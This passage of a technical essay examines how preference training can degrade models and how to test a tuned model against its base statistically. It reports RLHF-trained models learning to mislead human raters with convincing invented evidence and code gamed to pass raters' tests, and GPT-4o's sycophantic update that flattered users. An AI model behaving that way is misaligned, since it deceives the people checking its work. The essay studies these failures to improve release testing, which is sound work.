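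### Selected runs

Developers publish the models they decided to keep. The Olmo team tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for the preference stage, chose among the results using the same benchmarks it reports, and then tested the candidates by hand. It found that stopping early was important. The published scores therefore come from a carefully chosen run, and a developer who trains once with untested settings could do much worse.

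*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, describes a similar search. OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than an earlier recipe for Llama 3.1 had used, so settings that work for one model may not suit another. The report also gives the finished models' results on benchmarks held back from development, a partial safeguard against choosing a model that happens to do well on the benchmarks used during development.

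Random variation in the evaluation runs probably explains little of the Olmo 3 gains. If the errors on the 14 benchmarks with published variation are independent, the average over them has a standard deviation of about 0.18 points. The best of ten equally good models would then appear about 0.3 points better than it is. The preference stage raised the 7B Think model's average over all 17 benchmarks by 2.2 points. But this calculation accounts only for randomness in sampling answers. Training runs also differ in real quality, and the reports do not show how many rejected runs fell below the base model.

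### Losses from later stages

Anyone who compares only the base model with the finished one can blame the wrong training stage for a decline. On PopQA, a test of little-known facts, all four Olmo models improved by 3.9 to 4.8 points in the preference stage, then got worse during reinforcement learning. The finished 7B Instruct model scored 14.1, below its base score of 16.5, but it had scored 20.7 after the preference stage.

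Gains can disappear in the same way. On AlpacaEval, the 32-billion-parameter Think model rose from 69.1 to 78.6 in the preference stage. Reinforcement learning lowered the score to 74.2, and a longer run brought it back to 69.1, so comparing only the first and last scores would show no change.

The stages also interact. The developers ran reinforcement learning on a 7B Think model with and without the preference stage, DPO. The final model averaged 74.1 on ten benchmarks with DPO and 71.9 without it. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, but the difference suggests that the preference stage helps partly by preparing the model for later training.

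Olmo's reinforcement learning protected abilities by including training signals that measured them, as InstructGPT did with text prediction. The developers dropped the KL penalty in this stage and report that this caused no overoptimisation. However, when they trained only on exact instructions, the IFEval score rose while the AlpacaEval score fell. Mixing in maths, coding and chat tasks kept both scores high.

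### Losses inside an average

A benchmark score can stay the same while many of the answers change. The 7B Think model scored 74.9% on MMLU before the preference stage and 74.8% after it. A quarter of the questions could have gone from right to wrong, as long as nearly as many went from wrong to right. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and a loss in one can be hidden in the total. This happened in the earlier DPO run on Llama-3.1-8B, which improved general knowledge but lowered performance in law and history.

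Tests from outside the development team can find losses that the team's own benchmarks miss. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how well successive Olmo 3 checkpoints distinguish coherent descriptions of a source's methods from incoherent ones. The score fell from 0.44 to 0.39 in the preference stage, then rose to 0.53 and 0.61 after two rounds of reinforcement learning. The paper describes the improvement as monotonic, but its figures show the dip. The corresponding score for spotting fabricated statistics stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 throughout, so preference training neither caused nor removed this weakness.

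### Calibration and variety

Successful training can itself make a model worse in some respects. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% probability are right 70% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after fine-tuning, which again included more than the preference stage.

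The exact KL-penalised solution suggests why. Take a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, each with possible answers X and Y. X is right for 70% of them, and the calibrated base model answers X 70% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the expected rewards are 0.7 for X and 0.3 for Y, and tuning at β = 0.25 has these effects:

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
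| Probability of X | 70% | 92% |
| Chance that one answer is right | 58% | 67% |
| Chance that at least one of ten answers is right | 99% | 87% |

The tuned model is more accurate, as the exact guarantee implies, but its probabilities overstate how often X is right, and its answers vary less. Someone who samples ten answers and can check them all is better off with the base model.

A loss of variety does not always make a model less likely to solve a problem in repeated attempts. *Olmo 3* reports that DPO lowered the entropy of the Think model's responses, making them more predictable. Yet the chance of at least one correct answer rose on the AIME competition problems, even with 32 attempts per problem. The preference stage had therefore done more than make already likely answers more likely. This evidence comes from two small sets of maths problems, where extra variety is useful only if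 it leads to the correct answer. It is less relevant to tasks such as fiction, where readers may value variety itself.

Loss of variety is hard to measure from pretraining onward because pretrained models answer questions erratically without worked examples, and the examples can impose their layout on the answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares the outputs of two open models, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, at every stage. The study gives the pretrained models three examples and uses two versions of them, one with the original lists and emphasis and one without, to account for the effect of layout. Comparing the base model with the model after DPO largely avoids this problem, since both can answer without examples.

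### Wrong answers that people accept

Preference training may also leave accuracy unchanged but make mistakes harder to notice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes this as the usual form of reward hacking in large models. The model gets better at looking good to its evaluators, and its performance rarely collapses.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human raters. They compared models that had learned from demonstrations with the same models after RLHF, so the comparison is with the base model. There were two tasks:

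- **Reading.** A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and another from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chat models.
- **Programming.** A seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote Python programs. It earned a reward if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, of which there were 34 on average.

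The study sampled 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which model had written the response.

| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
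| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness hardly changed. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not depend on which model answered more questions correctly.

Wen and colleagues also examined how the tuned models misled people. On the reading task, both the base and tuned models invented evidence, but the tuned model's evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. On the programming task, the tuned model wrote less readable code that often passed the tests the raters wrote. In one case, its program passed all the rater-written tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the base model's program failed a rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The raters spent slightly longer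 on the tuned model's programs, so they had not become careless.

The tuned models were about as correct on average as their bases, but someone who must decide which answers to use could still be worse off. If half of a model's programs are wrong and the user accepts wrong ones at the rates in the table, the share of all programs that are both wrong and accepted rises from 15% to 24%.

### A failed replication

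Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute the reading results. They found that the training code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, although passages averaged about 5,000. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified about 86–88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the passage.

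So in most cases, neither the model in training nor the reward model could tell which answer was right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the tuned models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A base model that came with the code already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% according to the main text, although an appendix gives 36% to 70%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the passages again, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the learned reward rose.

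The covariance formula for the exact KL-penalised solution makes sense of both results. A reward model without access to the passage has almost no information about which answer is right, so its scores are nearly unrelated to correctness. Training on them makes the arguments more persuasive but leaves accuracy almost unchanged. When the reward model has the passage, its scores can be higher for correct answers, and accuracy rises.

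*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They defend their setup by pointing out that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that real raters with little time cannot check a long article either. This is a fair point about the reward model, but it is harder to justify training a model on questions it cannot answer. The reading results are better evidence about training with uninformed judges than about RLHF in general.

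The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited program length, which might have encouraged dense programs. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. They did not rerun this experiment or any of the human evaluations. The original evidence is also modest, because it comes from only ten raters and the rise in their error rate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

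### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. The best-documented failure of such training is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The updated model is compared with the previous deployed version of GPT-4o, which had also been through preference training. The case therefore shows a decline between two preference-trained models, but not that the updated model was worse than one trained only on demonstrations.

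OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI also thought the user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its shorter account from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

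Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately, but such changes can still favour flattery when combined. Suppose the reward for a frank answer is 1 higher than for a flattering one, and each of three changes lowers that difference by 0.4. After any one change, the frank answer's reward is still 0.6 higher, but after all three, the flattering answer's reward is 0.2 higher. If β = 0.25 and the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the odds in favour of the frank answer are 11 to 1 after one change and about 1 to 2.2 after all three.

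OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release:

- **Offline evaluations.** Scores on OpenAI's own test sets generally looked good, including those for behaviour, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy.
- **User tests.** A small number of users tried the new model, and the results suggested that they liked it.
- **Expert testers.** Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody listed sycophancy as a specific problem in these hands-on tests.

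OpenAI went with the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The user tests had the same weakness as the new reward, because both relied partly on what users liked at the time. A larger test of the same kind would not have shown whether the model's advice was good for users.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. As well as flattering users, the model encouraged anger and impulsive actions and reinforced users' doubts and negative emotions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests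 look good.

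## Statistical tests of one tuned model against its base

A test that compares the tuned model with its base after training can give a guarantee for the quality it measures. The developer draws fresh prompts, generates a response to each from both models and asks a judge which response is better. They release the tuned model only if a lower confidence bound on its win rate is above a threshold chosen in advance, and otherwise keep the base model. The guarantee needs no assumption about training, so it holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the preference data cover the tuned model's responses poorly, or the network cannot represent the optimum. It does not cover qualities that go unmeasured, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI's tests missed because none of them measured it.

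### Non-inferiority and its margin

A non-inferiority test checks whether a tuned model is worse than its base by less than a small allowed loss, called the margin. A test that required proof of improvement would almost always fail a tuned model exactly as good as its base. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), a paper on evaluating prediction models, gives the formal version. Let d be the tuned model's average score minus the base model's, and let m be the margin. The null hypothesis is that d ≤ −m, and the tuned model passes only if the lower confidence bound on d is above −m. The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results, and it should be small enough that a loss of that size would not matter in practice.

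Finding no significant decline is much weaker evidence. A model that wins 43 of 100 comparisons with its base is not significantly worse at the usual 5% level, yet its true win rate could easily be below 40%. Tests with fewer comparisons are more likely to miss a real decline.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated two rules for deciding whether to release a harmful model. One of the model's 32 abilities had declined by slightly more than the tolerated loss, and they drew 512 examples for each ability. A rule that blocked only statistically significant declines released the model in 99.7% of trials, while a non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%.

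### How many comparisons it takes

Score each comparison 1 if the tuned model wins, ½ for a tie and 0 if it loses. If the n comparisons are independent, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true win rate ≥ observed win rate − √(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

With δ = 5% and 1,000 comparisons, the subtracted term is 3.9 points. An observed win rate of 54% therefore has a lower bound of 50.1%, just enough to show that the tuned model wins more often than it loses.

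With a margin of 2 points, the lower bound has to reach 48%. A model that ties with its base in the test needs about 3,750 comparisons to pass. But a model truly as good as its base will score below 50% about half the time, so the developer needs more comparisons to give it a good chance of passing.

| Margin | Comparisons for an observed tie to pass | Comparisons for an equally good model to pass 80% of the time |
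|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 600 | 1,080 |
| 2 points | 3,750 | 6,760 |
| 1 point | 15,000 | 27,000 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any scores between 0 and 1. With a normal approximation, the lower bound for the 54% result would be 51.4%, and an observed win rate of 50% would pass a 2-point margin with about 1,690 comparisons. If there are no ties, an exact binomial test saves nearly as many comparisons without the approximation.

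### From advertising to language models

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, developed this kind of guarantee for systems that learn from logged decisions, such as which advertisement to show a visitor. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error probability δ. The algorithm then returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. If the minimum is the current policy's performance, this is a "no worse" guarantee. The procedure has three steps:

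1. Use a fifth of the logged data to find one candidate policy that seems likely to pass the test.
2. Compute a lower confidence bound on its performance from the remaining data.
3. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum, and otherwise report "No Solution Found".

The logs came from older policies, so Thomas and colleagues multiplied each recorded result by its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The average of this ratio under the candidate is the coverage coefficient. In the wrong-reward example at β = 1, the coefficient is 20, so 1,000 logged responses carry roughly as much information as 50 fresh ones. Language model developers can avoid this loss by generating new responses, but they then need new judgements.

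Thomas and colleagues tested the method with δ = 5% on a grid puzzle, a simulated car that has to climb a hill, and a marketing task built from a large company's data. It returned a policy below the minimum in under 0.6% of cases on the car task, and never on the other two. With their most cautious bound, the method needed 900 runs of the car task before it accepted an improvement.

This work led to Seldonian algorithms, which let the user set other constraints on a system's behaviour. The algorithms do not return a solution that might violate those constraints. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues applied the approach to RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025). They fit one model to judgements of helpfulness and another, the cost model, to judgements of harm. Training maximises helpfulness while keeping a deliberately high estimate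 of the average cost below a threshold. A final test computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost using held-out prompts. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns no model, and the developer can go back to the base model.

The test guarantees a low score from the cost model, but a low score may not mean low actual harm. It also compares that score with a fixed threshold, so a model could pass and still be more harmful than its base. In 30 runs with an allowed failure rate of 10%, Chittepu and colleagues observed no failures. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would occur about 4% of the time.

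In their other results, GPT-4 judged the tuned Llama 3.2 model more helpful than its base on 87 of 100 new prompts and equally helpful on two. Counting ties as half, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 76% on the tuned model's win rate. A hundred comparisons are enough to show an improvement when it is this large and the developer trusts the judge.

### Choosing the best checkpoint and checking early

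The bound applies to one model that the developer chose without looking at the test results. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all exactly as good as the base, and the developer runs 1,000 comparisons on each. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring checkpoint will win about 53% of its comparisons by chance. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) traces the need for pessimistic training to the same effect, in which choosing the highest of several noisy estimates tends to select one that is too high.

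In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 100 harmful candidates, releasing any that passed a test with a 5% error probability led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Dividing the error probability by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. With 20 checkpoints, the same correction lowers δ from 5% to 0.25% and raises the number of comparisons needed for a 2-point margin from about 3,750 to about 7,490 per checkpoint. Alternatively, the developer can use separate prompts to choose one checkpoint and test only that one, which takes about 3,750 new comparisons.

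Checking the result repeatedly and stopping as soon as it looks good causes a similar problem. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) simulated tests of how often an update changes behaviour outside its declared scope. Tests that recomputed an ordinary 5% bound after every five samples wrongly approved 33% of updates exactly at the limit.

A developer who wants to stop early can use a test based on betting. The developer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, before each comparison, bets a share of the current wealth, such as 20%, at even odds that the tuned model will win. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the true win rate is at most 50%, the expected wealth never rises, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the wealth after every comparison, stop if it reaches 20, and conclude that the tuned model is better.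 With a true win rate of 60%, this takes about 150 comparisons.

Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, run four such tests together to decide whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or changed it by less than a set tolerance. Each test must reach a wealth of 40 instead of 20, which keeps the chance of any wrong decision below 5%.

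The guarantee weakens with repeated releases. Thomas and colleagues originally stated that the chance of at least one bad release was at most 2δ over any number of rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ for k rounds, so the chance of at least one bad release in ten could be as high as 50% at δ = 5%. The losses each test tolerates also add up across releases, unless the developer compares each new model with the original base.

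### Related prompts and biased judges

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent comparisons, but test sets often contain several versions of one prompt. Suppose 1,000 comparisons come from 100 questions, each phrased in ten ways, and results for the same question have a correlation of 0.3. The standard error rises from 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points, and the lower bound from the normal approximation for a 54% win rate falls from 51.4% to 49.0%.

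*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, handles this by resampling prompts in whole families, each containing all translations and rewordings of one original request. The resulting intervals are approximate. For an exact bound, the developer can average the results for each question and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 100 averages, which gives a lower bound of only 42%.

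Collecting more comparisons does not correct a judge's bias. If a judge's preference for long answers adds 5 points to a true win rate of 49%, 10,000 comparisons will probably give an observed win rate near 54% and a lower confidence bound near 53%. The developer would then be confident that tuning had improved the model when it had not.

A sample of human judgements can correct an AI judge's estimate. Suppose an AI judge compares the two models' responses to 10,000 prompts, and people then judge the responses to 500 of those prompts, chosen at random. If the AI judge favours the tuned model 5 percentage points more often than people do on that sample, the developer subtracts 5 points from the AI judge's result on the full set. The uncertainty in the corrected result comes mostly from the 500 human judgements. Zhou and colleagues use this correction and also use the AI judge to help choose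 which prompts people label. In tests on multiple-choice questions, with the answer key used in place of human judgements, labelling prompts at random without an AI judge took on average 5.4 times as many labels as their method.

The reduction in human labels depends on the AI judge's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that a judge no more accurate than the model under test can at best halve the number of human labels needed. People also have to notice the errors, and the raters studied by Wen and colleagues often missed them.

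The judge must stay the same throughout the test. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five changes of judge version it studied affected how harshly the judge marked essays, but not in a consistent direction. A developer who compares new scores for the tuned model with old scores for the base may therefore be measuring a change in the judge rather than an effect of the tuning. The provider of one judge also restricted access to it during the study, so a developer may be unable to repeat an old evaluation.

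### Separate tests for separate abilities

To show that no ability has declined, the developer must test each one. If the developer releases the model only when it passes every test, each test can still use δ = 5%. A model that has become worse at medical advice can be released only if it passes the medical test by mistake, and adding a coding test doesn't make that more likely.

Each ability needs its own prompts, so testing ten abilities takes ten times as many comparisons as testing one. A good model is also more likely to fail at least one test by chance. If it passes each test 80% of the time and the tests are independent, it passes all ten only 11% of the time. To raise the chance of passing all ten to 80% with a 2-point margin, the developer needs about 12,400 comparisons per ability, or 124,000 in total, compared with 6,760 for one ability.

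Zhang and colleagues had this problem with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They tested each digit separately on about 36 examples and tolerated a loss of 3 percentage points. With so few examples, the Hoeffding lower bound at the 5% level is about 41 points below the observed difference in accuracy, so even a perfect network would have failed. The procedure always kept the old network, including when the new one was more accurate on average.

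When questions have known answers, testing both models on the same questions can reduce the number of questions and labels needed. Suppose one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions. The normal approximation then needs about 680 questions for a 2-point margin, while Hoeffding's inequality needs 15,000. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses the fact that identical answers must get identical scores, so people need to label only the questions where the models' answers differ. But its theorem excludes preferences and judges' verdicts.

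A separate test for each ability still measures an average. Like the Olmo model's MMLU score, that average can hide answers that went from right to wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies these changes, called negative flips.

### When the tuned model fails the test

The simplest fallback is to keep the base model. Since this cannot cause a decline, the chance of releasing a model that has fallen by more than the margin is at most δ for each attempt. The share of bad models among those released can still be much higher than δ. Suppose δ is 5% and a developer tests 100 models. Ninety have fallen by just over the margin and each has a 5% chance of passing, while ten are good and each has an 80% chance. On average, 4.5 bad models and 8 good ones pass, so 36% of the releases are bad.

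Another option is to return to an earlier checkpoint. If the developer tests that checkpoint only after a later one has failed, it counts as another candidate and needs fresh data or a stricter bound. Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure that avoids this requirement, in which the developer fixes the order of the checkpoints in advance, tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. If the order runs from earliest to latest, the developer can release the last checkpoint that passed. However, an unlucky result for an early checkpoint rules out all the later ones.

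The developer can also answer with the tuned model only a fraction α of the time, and with the base model otherwise. The average reward of this mixture is

J(mixture) = J(base) + α · [J(tuned) − J(base)].

If the tuned model is worse than the base by 0.3 on average, using it for a tenth of responses lowers the average by 0.03. A win rate's distance from 50% shrinks in the same proportion. For example, an exact tie in 500 comparisons gives a lower bound of 44.5% on the tuned model's win rate against the base, which is below the 48% that a 2-point margin requires. A mixture that uses the tuned model for a third of responses has a lower bound of 48.2%, which passes. The developer can choose α, the fraction of responses that come from the tuned model, after seeing the result, because the single bound on the tuned model gives a bound for every α.

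The mixture reduces any improvement by the same factor, and someone who receives a harmful response from the tuned model still suffers the full harm. The loss scales exactly by α only if the choice between models applies to a whole response, or to a whole conversation when later messages depend on earlier ones. Thomas and colleagues used mixtures that made a new choice at every step, which kept the search close to the original policy but does not give this exact scaling.

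*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses rejection sampling to filter a new policy's outputs, so that a policy too risky to release unchanged can still meet a limit on expected risk.

### New prompts and rare failures

The guarantee covers only prompts like those in the test. Thomas et al. and Chittepu et al. both assume that conditions stay the same after release. If 10% of users' prompts are of a kind the test left out, and the tuned model loses every comparison on them, a lower bound of 50.1% falls to 45.1%.

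Detecting rare failures takes much larger samples. To show with 95% confidence that a model gives a dangerous response less than once in 10,000 times, a developer must check about 30,000 responses and find no failures. An overall win rate is even less sensitive. A failure in one response per thousand lowers it by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a Hoeffding bound that precise takes about 1.5 million comparisons. The model in the earlier example that gave a terrible response one time in five would easily pass a win-rate test, because it won 59% of comparisons.

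### Compared with the training-time theorems

The theorems on pessimistic training require far more data partly because they cover every model that training could produce. In the Hoeffding formula, choosing among J checkpoints replaces log(1/δ) with log(J/δ). The bound for χPO contains a similar term, log(|Π|/δ), where |Π| is the number of possible models. With the earlier value of about 1,000 for this term, the Hoeffding formula would require about 1.25 million comparisons for a 2-point margin, instead of the 3,750 needed to test one finished model.

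The theorems, however, need no judgements beyond the preference data used for training. They rest on premises that are hard to check, such as that the network can represent the optimum. The bound from the correlation between learned and true rewards is easier to check, because the developer can test its main premise with trusted ratings of the base model's responses. For a test of the finished model, the developer can meet most of the conditions by sampling prompts independently, fixing the model and margin in advance, and checking the judge's verdicts against people's.

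The method of Chittepu and colleagues combines the two approaches. Pessimism during training makes the model more likely to pass the final test, which remains valid even if the assumptions behind that training were wrong.
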